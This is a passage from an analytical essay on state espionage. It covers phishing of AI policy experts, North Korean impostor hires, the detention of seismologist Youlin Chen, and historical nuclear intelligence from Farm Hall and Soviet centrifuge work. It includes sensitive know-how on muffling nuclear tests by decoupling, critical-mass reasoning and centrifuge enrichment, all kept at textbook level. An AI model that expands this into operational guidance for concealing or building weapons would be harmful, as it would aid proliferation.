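Intruders can also start a conversation by posing as someone the target knows of. On 1 October the security company Proofpoint described a hacking group it calls TA419, which had been writing to American specialists in AI policy under the names of real people. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the findings from reports by Reuters and CNN. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls for AI.

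People who work on policy often get requests like these and usually want to say yes. The hackers waited until later emails to send malware or try to trick the reader into giving up a password. Someone who has already exchanged a few friendly emails with a supposed colleague is less likely to suspect an attachment. A compromised mailbox can hold years of drafts and contacts, and it gives the hackers a genuine account to use when writing to the next person.

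The group approached fewer than ten people, in think tanks, universities and law firms. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. That information also has commercial value, because a Chinese company that learns of a new export control a few months early can buy the chips before the rule takes effect.

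Hackers had earlier used a similar trick on people closer to the technology. In May 2024, Proofpoint described emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. The sender claimed to have a problem with an AI tool and attached a file that installed SugarGh0st, a program that controls a computer remotely. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had sent the same malware to its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The company said its filters had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which an employer's filters do not cover.

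Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. None of these is conclusive alone, because groups share and sell malware, anyone can rent a server, and several governments would like to read the email of people who advise on American export controls. Together they make a stronger case, and a long record of activity by the same group would strengthen it further. Proofpoint has traced TA419's attacks on American and Japanese organizations back to at least 2025. Even so, "China-aligned" doesn't necessarily mean employed by the Ministry of State Security. The term can also cover a contractor who sells stolen mailboxes to the government. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

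### Applicants under false names

An impostor who gets hired doesn't need to trick anyone into opening a file. Anthropic warned investors about false applicants and expects more of them. The company did not identify them in the sentence Constantin quotes, and some may have been ordinary fraudsters seeking a salary.

The best-known users of false identities are North Korean IT workers. Their government has sent thousands of them abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to earn foreign currency by working remotely for companies that don't know whom they have hired. The worker applies with a stolen or borrowed American identity, often with a doctored photograph. Once hired, the worker asks the company to send a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs remote-access software. The worker then logs in from abroad but appears to be working in, for example,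 Arizona or New Jersey. Ding's colleague gave a similar false impression of Ding's location by scanning his badge.

Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona and helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

An applicant with a false identity can pass a careful hiring process. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to spot online fraud, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, a background check and reference checks. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security team cut it off within the hour. The company said it had lost no data and later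 identified the engineer as North Korean.

Most of these workers want a salary. Their government takes a large share of it and uses part of that to pay for weapons. But the workers get the same access as any other employee. American prosecutors said in June 2025 that one overseas worker had reached files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including files covered by US controls on exporting military technology. Other workers have copied source code and threatened to publish it unless their former employer paid.

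Amazon counted thousands of suspected North Korean attempts to get hired, which shows how little effort it takes to apply. A leading AI lab is a harder target than most companies because it pays well enough to be selective and wants many of its researchers in the office. An impostor would probably find it easier to join one of the lab's contractors.

### What each method can get

A false employee can probably learn the most. Someone who works with a team for a year sees its code, reads its internal discussions and learns from colleagues why certain choices failed. This is one of the few covert ways to acquire tacit knowledge, but the impostor must be good enough to do the job. A service with such people might get more from them by having them build AI at home, unless the target lab is far ahead. North Korea has few openings for them at home and needs the dollars they earn, so it has more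 reason to place them at foreign companies.

A hidden microphone is useful for learning a company's intentions, because executives discuss when a model will be ready, which customers are about to sign and what they plan to tell the government. They rarely explain the technical details an engineer would need to reproduce the work. A recorder also captures hours of small talk, and if the recordings are stored on a memory card, somebody has to return to collect it. Live transmission avoids that trip but gives the security team a signal to detect.

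Email theft takes longer than a live meeting to produce current information, but it covers much more. It yields documents, contacts and a record of who disagrees with whom, and hackers can attempt it against many people at once. How close they get to a lab's technology depends on whose account they steal. An engineer's password might give them access to source code if the lab has no second check on log-ins, but a policy analyst's mailbox will not contain any.

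Following and befriending people yields the least at first. It is mainly useful for preparing something else, such as a recruitment attempt or a convincing fake email. It is also the hardest method for a company to detect, because most of it happens away from the office and much of it is legal.

The risks to the people carrying out these operations differ just as much. An employee who plants a device may end up in an American jail, while a hacker or remote worker abroad can usually fail without being arrested and try again. This helps explain why there are thousands of known attempts by hackers and remote workers but very few known cases of planted microphones.

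### Why it is hard to name the state

Investigators often begin with a suspect's nationality, travel and contacts. These are poor evidence because so many innocent people share them. AI companies employ thousands of engineers from abroad, many of whom have family in their home countries and some of whom get job offers from governments there. A payment, a request for particular information or proof of a handover is better evidence. Competent intelligence officers try to hide these from the police, so a lack of such evidence does not clear a suspect.

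The government may also know more than it will use in court. If an agency intercepted a foreign official discussing an agent, it could lose the source by revealing the intercept. Prosecutors may then settle for a lesser charge, such as eavesdropping, that they can prove with ordinary evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person charged this way was also a spy.

Officials and companies that announce a case have their own reasons to stress a foreign threat. On the day prosecutors revealed Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, linked it to "winning the global super intelligence race". OpenAI also promoted its own models, saying they had helped it understand the recorder and work out who had planted it. Security companies attract customers by exposing hackers. These motives do not make the underlying facts false, and OpenAI did find a recorder behind its television, but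 they are a reason to give more weight to the evidence than to how officials and companies describe it.

Attribution is strongest for the North Korean workers. Investigators have traced their pay, searched the houses where the laptops were running and obtained guilty pleas from American accomplices. They could also compare hundreds of similar cases, so a mistake about one worker would not undermine the overall attribution.

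## Youlin Chen, a seismologist questioned in Chinese detention

Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, has been in Chinese custody since November 2024. His family believes China arrested him to learn what he knows. For an intelligence service, arresting and questioning a specialist who visits the country is simpler than bugging a room or having an officer pose as a colleague. Chen studies the shock waves from North Korea's underground nuclear tests, not AI. His research is public, so if China is holding him for his knowledge, it must want something his papers leave out.

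### From the airport to a closed courtroom

Chen, who is 54, was born in China, became a US citizen in 2011 and lives in the Boston area. In October 2024 he flew to China to see his family and also lectured at two universities. On 5 November, agents of the Beijing State Security Bureau arrested him at the airport as he prepared to fly home. They accused him of espionage because of research he had done for the US government, according to *Dr. Youlin Chen*, a case page by the Foley Foundation, an American group that campaigns for hostages. The authorities charged him on 1 May 2025. In China, espionage carries a sentence of up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases.

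Most of what outsiders know about his treatment comes from his wife, Yufang Rong, also a seismologist. She spoke in July 2026 to Jonathan Landay, the Reuters journalist who first reported the case. She said that at first Chen had to sit all day on a hard stool and could not stand, read or exercise. He could not get medicine for his diabetes, and he has since lost 30 to 40 pounds.

Chinese law lets investigators hold a suspect in a national security case outside ordinary detention centres for up to six months, under "residential surveillance at a designated location". The authorities charged Chen four days before he had been detained for six months, so he may well have been held this way, but that is only an inference from the dates.

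Rong hired a Chinese lawyer, but Chen had no access to him for 434 days, according to *Senator Markey Statement on the Wrongful Detention of Dr. Youlin Chen* (Markey, 2026). Edward Markey is a Democratic senator from Chen's home state of Massachusetts. By that count, the lawyer first got access to Chen around mid-January 2026, eight months after the charge.

US embassy staff could visit Chen once a month for about half an hour, always with Chinese officials in the room, and could not discuss the case. They read Rong's letters aloud, and Chen dictated his replies. They also noted how he looked and seemed mentally, Rong said in AsiaOne's *Wife of US seismologist held in China says Trump will ask Xi* (2026). The lawyer was not allowed to tell her about his visits to Chen.

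A Beijing court tried Chen behind closed doors on 20 October 2026. The trial lasted one day, and embassy staff could not attend. Raw Story's *Trump's pal snubs him with a secret spy trial for American scientist* (2026) summarises what two US officials and Rong told Reuters about the trial. As of 9 December, Chen was still in custody and the court had not announced a verdict, though one could come before the end of the month. A conviction is almost certain, since Chinese courts convicted more than 99 percent of defendants last year, according to the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Rong expects her husband to come home through "a political solution, not something that happens in court".

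### Quiet diplomacy, then threats

In December 2025 Markey and two other senators urged Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to designate Chen as wrongfully detained, a label that makes a prisoner's release a diplomatic priority. Rubio did so on 19 March 2026, but the administration did not announce it because it hoped to negotiate in private. Donald Trump raised the case with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, during a visit to Beijing in May. American officials told Rong that Xi had promised to look into it.

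Nothing happened, and in July the family went public. Eric Lebson, a former US national security official, advises them through Global Reach, a nonprofit that works to free Americans detained abroad. He said Chinese officials did not seem to be acting on Xi's commitment (Tang, 2026, *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China*). KIRO 7 reported that the State Department then confirmed it had asked China directly for Chen's immediate release. According to Rong, Trump raised the case again when Xi came to Washington in September. The trial took place less than four weeks later.

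US officials have since begun to threaten consequences. They expected Trump to ask a third time at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China tries US seismologist despite US requests for his release*. They said that if China refuses to discuss the case, the State Department may advise Americans to reconsider travelling there. Its current advice is only to "exercise increased caution". The department softened its advice to that level in November 2024, when China released three other Americans and Chen had been in custody for three weeks. The administration may also declare China a state sponsor of wrongful detention, which could deter some companies from doing business there and lead to sanctions on Chinese officials.

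Whether such threats can work depends partly on why China detained him. If it wanted his expertise, it has had two years to question him, and he probably has little left to tell. He would then be useful mainly as a bargaining chip, and a strong enough incentive might persuade Beijing to release him. But a debriefing at home could reveal what China still did not know, which gives Beijing a reason to hold him even after it has finished questioning him.

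### Is he held for what he knows?

Rong says interrogators have questioned Chen more than 100 times and wanted to know about his research into how North Korean tests show up in seismic recordings. Lebson believes China wants to use Chen's expertise to get better at concealing its own underground tests, and says nuclear testing experts consulted by Global Reach had a similar concern. Global Reach has also called the arrest "likely an effort by Chinese officials to learn about" American methods of detecting tests, and knowing those methods would help anyone trying to hide a test.

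The theory is plausible, but all of this comes from the family and its advisers, who are trying to get him home. Neither Landay nor AsiaOne explains how Rong learned the number or subject of the interrogations, given how little the embassy staff and the lawyer are allowed to pass on. She may be protecting a source.

Even if the number of sessions is exactly right, it averages little more than one a week, which also fits an ordinary espionage investigation. An officer who believed that Chen's research was spying would also question him about it repeatedly, hoping for a confession. The wording of the questions would be much better evidence of the interrogators' purpose. Questions about who paid for a study and who received the data would help build a criminal case, while questions about how small an explosion he could have detected, or why he left a particular station out of his analysis, would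 suggest that the interrogators wanted his expertise. The family has described the topic of the sessions but has not published any questions.

In July, China's foreign ministry rejected the American label of wrongful detention but did not deny that Chen was in prison, as CBS News noted in *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026). In September, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the "relevant US person" was suspected of activities that endanger national security, and that "there is no such thing as wrongful detention" in China. He did not specify the activities.

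One possible accusation concerns the data Chen used in his research. In December 2020 he wrote a technical report that used recordings from across Asia, including stations in China, to better monitor nuclear tests and estimate their size, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. The State Department and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have funded his work. Lebson says the Chinese data were public and that Chinese academics collaborated on the research. That might not protect Chen, because human rights groups argue that Chinese authorities can classify public data as secret after the fact. In 2023 China also extended its counter-espionage law to any documents and data that bear on national security.

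A man who analyses Chinese recordings for an American military laboratory could look like a spy to a state security officer with no interest in seismology. This explanation is at least as simple as the family's. Both could be true, since officers who arrested Chen over data could have realised later that he was worth questioning as an expert.

Chen has never held a security clearance or done classified work, and the cover of the 2020 report is marked "approved for public release". These facts make the espionage charge hard to believe, but they also weaken the theory that China detained him for his knowledge, because he could not have told interrogators what the US government's secret detection systems can do.

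### How to muffle a nuclear explosion

Lebson is worried about a technique called decoupling. A nuclear device that explodes in tightly packed rock melts and crushes the rock around it and sends strong waves through the earth. If the same device explodes in the middle of a large underground cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves.

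The United States measured the effect in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 it set off a 5.3-kiloton explosion there, called Salmon, and in 1966 it set off a much smaller one, Sterling, in the cavity Salmon had left. Springer and colleagues (1968) found in *The Sterling Experiment* that the cavity had weakened the low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70.

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude, written $m_b$, a logarithmic measure of the waves that pass through the earth's interior. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) studied Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and related magnitude to the yield $Y$ in kilotons:

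$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45, which stations around the world would pick up. Each tenfold reduction in the waves lowers the magnitude by one, so setting off the same device in a cavity that makes the waves 70 times weaker would lower it by $\log_{10} 70$, or about 1.85, to 2.6. Few people would notice an explosion of that size, because the US Geological Survey estimates that more than a million earthquakes a year fall between magnitudes 2 and 3.

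In February 2026 the Trump administration accused China of using decoupling to mask a low-yield test on 22 June 2020. American officials put the event's magnitude at 2.75. The formula gives a yield of about 1.6 kilotons for a decoupled explosion of that magnitude, but it was fitted to larger blasts and is rough at this size. A small earthquake could produce the same reading, so the magnitude alone is not evidence of a bomb. China denies conducting a test.

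Decoupling is also difficult. Based on the size of the Sterling cavity, a one-kiloton device would need a cavity nearly 50 metres across, hundreds of metres underground. The country would have to dig out more than 50,000 cubic metres of rock or salt and put it where satellite images would not reveal the project. The cavity also weakens high-frequency vibrations less than low-frequency ones, so a sensitive station close enough to record them may still detect the blast. A country planning a decoupled test would therefore want to know what the nearest stations can detect and how analysts interpret the recordings.

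### What an expert could add to the papers

Part of an analyst's skill is choosing between published methods. The international monitoring network gave North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, a magnitude of 6.1. The Semipalatinsk formula converts that to a yield of about 160 kilotons. A formula fitted to American tests in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy, uses constants of 3.92 and 0.81 instead and gives about 490 kilotons. Anyone can look up both formulas, but it takes experience to judge which test site's rock is more like the rock under a North Korean mountain, how deep the device was, and how far to trust the answer.

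Telling small explosions from earthquakes takes judgement too. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Landay found that Chen's 2020 report dealt with this problem for North Korea's six tests. Comparing the two kinds of wave works well when many stations have recorded an event clearly, but at magnitude 2.6 there may be only one or two usable recordings, each full of noise.

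An experienced analyst then draws on knowledge that rarely gets into papers. One station's instruments may be unreliable in winter. The crust along a certain route may absorb shear waves, so an earthquake on the far side looks like a bomb. A nearby quarry may blast on weekday afternoons. Papers also tend to report the cases where a method worked, but the author will remember the ones he dropped and how nervous he was about the threshold he published. A good AI engineer has the same kind of knowledge about training runs.

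A country hiding a nuclear test would care most about where detection fails, which is publicly known in broad outline. Stone (2026), in *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing*, described how the accusation against China had exposed the limits of monitoring low-yield tests. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* quotes an article on the same dispute saying that the monitoring network can spot blatant violations but struggles with low-yield tests. The organisation that runs the network has said it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, but that figure assumes no decoupling, and sensitivity varies by location. Chen has worked with recordings from inside China, so he probably knows more than most Americans about which parts of the country are hard to monitor from outside.

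Chen also knows what his sponsors asked for. If the State Department paid him to improve one kind of measurement, that suggests it was dissatisfied with the existing one. Interrogators can learn this from somebody who has never seen classified material.

Still, it is easy to exaggerate what China would gain. It has good seismologists, some of whom worked with Chen and could simply have asked him. It can also compare what its own stations recorded with what it knows about its own tests, which no American outside government can do. Much of an analyst's judgement comes out only when he is looking at data. Interrogators could show Chen recordings and ask what he saw, but nobody has reported that they did. The Allied officers who questioned captured German scientists in 1945 had more to gain, because those scientists knew real secrets.

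An employee of a leading AI lab would be more like those Germans than like Chen. Labs publish much less than academic seismologists, and a senior engineer knows about models and methods that nobody outside the company has seen. If China did think it worth questioning Chen 100 times about research that anyone can download, it would have a much stronger reason to question such an engineer.

### Min Zin's contacts

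Min Zin, 53, the other American in China whom the US government has designated as wrongfully detained, has quite different expertise. He runs a think tank that studies Myanmar, where he was born. He was a student activist in the 1988 pro-democracy movement and later took a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Scholars at Risk (2026), a group that tracks attacks on academics. Chinese authorities detained him on 3 June 2026 as he landed in Kunming, in south-western China, on his way to an academic conference. Diplomats and other sources said a Chinese academic institution had invited him (NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026)).

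The BBC reported that Beijing has accused Chen of spying. By late September he had been held for more than 100 days in what human rights groups call a "black site", unable to see or speak to his wife, Sylvia Zin (CBS News' *Wife of American scholar wrongfully detained in China* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post reported on 9 December that the authorities had recently moved him to criminal detention. This appears to be a sign that they will prosecute him, though the charges remain unclear. The move came roughly six months after his arrest, so he too may have spent that time under residential surveillance.

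Min Zin, who has no technique to teach, is likely to have contacts, such as people inside Myanmar who talk to researchers, exiles who organise against the military, and donors who support them. China has many uses for that information because it has a long border with Myanmar and deals with both the military and several of the armed groups that fight it. Names are also much easier to extract than a seismologist's judgement, because they need no demonstration and the police may find them on a seized phone without questioning him. The information goes out of date as people move or change their numbers, but until then it endangers people who are still free. Chen's colleagues are unlikely to be arrested because of anything he tells his interrogators.

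Min Zin may also have been useful to China simply because he was American. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Transnational Repression Is Being Met With a Deafening Silence* points out that he disappeared only weeks after Trump met Xi in Beijing, and argues that China wanted to test the White House and show off its leverage. The publicity partly fits that reading, since China confirmed his arrest within nine days, whereas Chen's case stayed out of the news for 20 months. But that silence was partly Washington's choice, and the date of a conference might explain the timing of Min Zin's arrest just as well.

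American politicians have disagreed about what Chen's case means for other researchers. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Statement on the Wrongful Detention of American Dr. Youlin Chen* (2026) used the case to argue for careful scrutiny of research with Chinese institutions. Markey said such work had long benefited both countries and worried that the arrest would scare academics away from it. Scrutiny of research projects would have done little to protect Chen, whose sponsors were the State Department and the Air Force and who had gone to China to see his family. Similarly, an AI lab that vets every partnership would still leave its engineers at risk when they visit their parents in China.

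## What captured German scientists yielded after 1945

Outsiders can only guess what China has learned from Youlin Chen, but they know much more about the German nuclear scientists the Allies detained at the end of the Second World War, because Britain and the United States have declassified many of the records. Britain secretly recorded the conversations of ten of them for six months. The Soviet Union put others to work for about a decade, and Western intelligence officers questioned many of those when they came home.

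### A country house with microphones

In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, set up the Alsos Mission to follow the Allied armies and find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, knew many German physicists personally but had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could question them without giving much away. When his old friend Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, asked whether the Americans were working on a bomb, Goudsmit replied that they had been busy with more important things, and Heisenberg went into captivity believing that Germany was ahead.

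In July 1945 the Allies flew Heisenberg and nine colleagues to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. They included Otto Hahn, whose experiments had led to the discovery of nuclear fission, and Max von Laue, who had done no work on fission. According to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995), Groves apparently wanted above all to keep the group away from the Soviets and the French. The British called the prisoners guests and treated them well, but had bugged the bedrooms and living rooms. When Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, wondered aloud whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British didn't know "the real Gestapo methods", according to a 1992 essay in The New York Review of Books.

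On 6 August, shortly before dinner, the officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. Hahn told the others at the table. Heisenberg suggested that some amateur had fooled the Americans, and Hahn called Heisenberg a second-rater. They believed the news only after the BBC's nine o'clock bulletin. The British then left them alone, expecting them to talk it over, and they talked until after midnight. Walther Gerlach, who had run the German programme at the end of the war, went to his room and sobbed.

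The listeners learned much about why Germany had failed. The programme had never completed a working reactor. A bomb needs almost pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Karl Wirtz said only one man had been working on the most promising way to separate it, and Erich Bagge complained that Heisenberg had treated separation as secondary. Heisenberg said he would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Wirtz accused Gerlach and Diebner of working against the rest of the group.

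Few prisoners would volunteer such things to an interrogator. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* also records Gerlach telling Hahn that they must not say in front of the British officers that they should have done more, because some things "one cannot discuss in the presence of Englishmen".

The prisoners also learned from their captors' questions. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker correctly guessed that the Americans had made the Hiroshima bomb by separating uranium isotopes, because the officers who questioned him had shown more interest in that than in anything else.

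### Thirteen tons of uranium

Late that evening Hahn asked Heisenberg how the bomb worked. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Heisenberg's answer depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain this chain reaction. He admitted that he had never calculated it for uranium, and then tried to do so on the spot.

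He assumed that every neutron produces two more. A large explosion requires about $10^{24}$ fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. Because $2^{80}$ is about $10^{24}$, the neutrons have to double 80 times. He took the distance a neutron travels between collisions to be 6 centimetres. Each collision sends it off in a random direction, so after 80 steps it has typically moved away from its starting point by only the square root of 80 times one step:

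$$R \approx 6 \text{ cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54 \text{ cm}$$

Heisenberg said that a ball of uranium with this radius would weigh about a ton. It would actually weigh nearly 13 tons. Bernstein and Cassidy note that no bomber of the time could carry that much.

Heisenberg's method was a bigger mistake than his slip in arithmetic. He had worked out how big the ball must be to keep a typical line of neutrons inside through all 80 doublings, but a bomb can lose neutrons throughout the explosion and still work. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so the reaction can grow even if more than half of them escape. A small ball loses too many because so much of it is close to the surface. The critical size is the size at which gains and losses balance, and it doesn't depend on the number of doublings.

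His figure of 6 centimetres was also wrong. Bernstein and Cassidy give the real distance between fissions as about 17 centimetres. With that number, his method would have given an even worse answer, about 280 tons.

On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with the correct theory. He now treated the neutrons as spreading through the metal and leaking out at the surface. For a ball inside a tamper, a heavy shell that sends some of the escaping neutrons back, the critical radius is

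$$R_c = \frac{\pi}{2}\, l$$

where $l$ is a length that depends on how far neutrons travel between collisions and how fast they multiply. This gave him 6.2 centimetres. The New York Review of Books puts the corresponding mass at 16 kilograms, although a solid uranium ball of that size weighs about 19. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so Heisenberg now had the right order of magnitude. He had needed eight days, newspapers and the knowledge that an aircraft had carried such a bomb.

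He could have done this years earlier. Rudolf Peierls, a former student of his who had moved to Britain, published a general analysis of critical size in 1939, and *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* finds Heisenberg's error all the more remarkable because of it. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch estimated that a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235. Their estimate was too low by a factor of roughly a hundred, which made a bomb look easier to build, and it persuaded first the British and then the Americans to try.

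### Did Heisenberg know all along?

Some evidence suggests Heisenberg had once had a more accurate estimate of the critical mass. An anonymous report to the German army in early 1942 put it between 10 and 100 kilograms. At dinner on 6 August 1945, after Heisenberg said a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, Hahn asked why he used to say 50 kilograms.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it. In their view, he suspected that the British might be listening and wanted to save German knowledge as a bargaining chip. They explain the 54-centimetre ball as a simplification for Hahn, who was a chemist. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to think he was concealing a deeper understanding. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939 - 1945* (2016) describes the view of the physicist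 Hans Bethe, who took the talk of tons as a sign that Heisenberg had never worked on a weapon, since he was still using a guess from before the war.

The bargaining-chip theory is hard to believe. After nine o'clock Heisenberg knew that the Allies had built a bomb, so they didn't need him to tell them the critical mass. Eight days later he explained the correct theory in the same bugged house. McCauley (2024) gives a better explanation in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*. The formula in the lecture is the one Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939. It applies equally to a bomb, but he had misinterpreted the feature that makes it apply. He had probably remembered somebody else's figure of 50 kilograms and never checked it.

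His motives are harder to establish. On the first evening Weizsäcker said the physicists had not built a bomb because they had not wanted to, "on principle". Hahn said he didn't believe it, and Bagge told Diebner it was absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for everyone. Laue later wrote that the group had worked out this version over meals, with Weizsäcker leading the discussion, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

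Britain and the United States released the transcripts in 1992, but readers continued to disagree about them. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) describes how the journalist Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb, while the historian Paul Lawrence Rose used the transcripts to condemn him as a German nationalist. Most historians thought the transcripts supported Mark Walker's earlier account that German scientists and officials believed a bomb could not be ready in time for the war but did not conspire to prevent one.

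No recordings of the prisoners' conversations survive. The British recorded on shellac discs, which they resurfaced and reused, and they transcribed only the passages they considered important. Most of the German wording is also lost, because the staff kept mainly English translations. The technical passages are more reliable than the rest, because readers can check Heisenberg's calculations. When the prisoners discussed their own motives, they were frightened and already wondering how they would look at home.

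### To work on the Black Sea

The Soviet Union wanted Germans who could build things. By the end of 1945, it had gathered well over a hundred technicians for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists, according to *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history by the CIA officer Lowenhaupt that the agency kept secret until 1994.

Not all of the German scientists were captives in the ordinary sense. A Soviet physicist persuaded Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, to go to the Soviet Union, while Adolf Krebs was flown to Moscow for a job interview he had not agreed to. Many of the scientists lived near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and censors read their letters home. The Soviets also rewarded success. Nikolaus Riehl, whose group produced uranium metal, received a Stalin Prize and became a Hero of the Soviet Union after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

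Some analysts have estimated that German specialists sped up the Soviet weapons programme by five to ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That estimate seems too high for the first bomb, which used plutonium and followed an American design that spies had supplied. The Germans' main contribution to that bomb was Riehl's uranium. They contributed more to the later effort to enrich uranium, for which another German group developed a nickel barrier that Soviet plants adopted.

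In 1946 the Soviets moved Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked for the German air force, from a prisoner-of-war camp to Sukhumi. There he joined a group under Max Steenbeck, a German physicist they had also captured. The group's job was to separate uranium isotopes with a gas centrifuge.

### How the centrifuge separates uranium

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The two are hard to separate chemically because they behave almost identically, but a centrifuge can separate them by their slight difference in weight.

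Engineers first combine the uranium with fluorine to make a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A molecule of it weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. They feed the gas into a thin upright cylinder, called a rotor, which spins in a vacuum so that air does not slow it down. The spinning throws the gas outwards, and the heavier molecules crowd against the wall a little more than the lighter ones. The ratio of light to heavy molecules at the centre exceeds the ratio at the wall by a factor of

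$$\alpha = e^{\,\Delta M\, v^2 / 2RT}$$

where $\Delta M$ is the difference in weight (0.003 kilograms per mole), $v$ the speed of the wall, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. The machine that Zippe later built in the United States had a wall speed of about 350 metres per second, slightly faster than sound in air. At room temperature that makes $\alpha$ about 1.08, an advantage of 8 percent.

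The gas also circulates slowly inside the rotor, in one direction near the centre and in the other along the wall. This builds up the small difference from one end of the rotor to the other. A tube at one end draws off gas with slightly more uranium-235, and a tube at the other end removes the rest. The enriched gas then passes through a long series of other centrifuges, called a cascade.

Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 90 percent takes nearly a hundred steps if each gains 8 percent. Gaseous diffusion, which pumps the gas through barriers full of tiny holes, gains only about 0.4 percent per step, so it needs more than 1,600 steps and far more electricity.

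The principle was well known, and the Americans had tried centrifuges during the war, but Groves dropped them partly because the test machines kept breaking down. As a long rotor speeds up, it passes through speeds at which it shakes violently. Steenbeck's group made the rotor short enough to run below those speeds. It stood on a needle, and magnets held the top upright without touching it, so there was very little friction. These parts are easy to describe, but the group needed years of testing to make them work together.

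### Zippe rebuilds it in Virginia

The Soviets took the Germans off secret work in the early 1950s but held them for a few more years, working on harmless projects, so that their knowledge would go out of date. Zippe was released in 1956 and joined a German company, Degussa. At a conference in 1957, he realised that the Soviet design was well ahead of what Western researchers were building.

Burr (2015) writes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that Zippe came to the attention of American intelligence and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw US nuclear work. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, an early CIA report on the Soviet centrifuge project drew on an interview with a returned German prisoner of war. That description fits Zippe, but also others who had worked with him.

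The commission wanted to see the machine run rather than rely on intelligence officers' notes of what Zippe remembered. In 1958 it brought him to the University of Virginia, on $10,000 a year, to reproduce what he had done for the Soviets. He worked from memory in a small laboratory and described the results in a report in July 1960. Union Carbide, an American company, then took up the design. Its team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

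The commission was alarmed at how easy this was. In 1960 Union Carbide estimated that even a country with little industry could make material for a nuclear weapon in about eight years with help from a more advanced one. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to keep further centrifuge research secret. Zippe, who had brought the Americans the design, could not work on a classified project because he was a foreigner, so he went back to Degussa. But his 1960 report stayed unclassified, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he had got a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

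### Questioning the people who came back

Like Zippe, some 3,000 German scientists whom the Soviets had deported came home between 1949 and 1958, according to *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, and the British had already begun mass interrogations of returning prisoners of war in the late 1940s. Most of those prisoners knew no secret formulas, but they could say where the Soviets had built atomic plants, aircraft factories and rocket centres because they had dug foundations and carried equipment there.

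The Americans and British prepared for the scientists' return years in advance. Lowenhaupt describes how US Army codebreakers intercepted the Germans' letters and British analysts searched them for clues. The allies expanded this effort in 1951 as Operation Dragon. The censors removed place names but let people write about the weather. The analysts compared these descriptions with Soviet weather charts and narrowed one group's location to a stretch of the Urals. They then matched a scientist's account of his train journey with the railway timetable and put the group within about 30 miles of Kyshtym, where the Soviets had made the plutonium for their first bomb.

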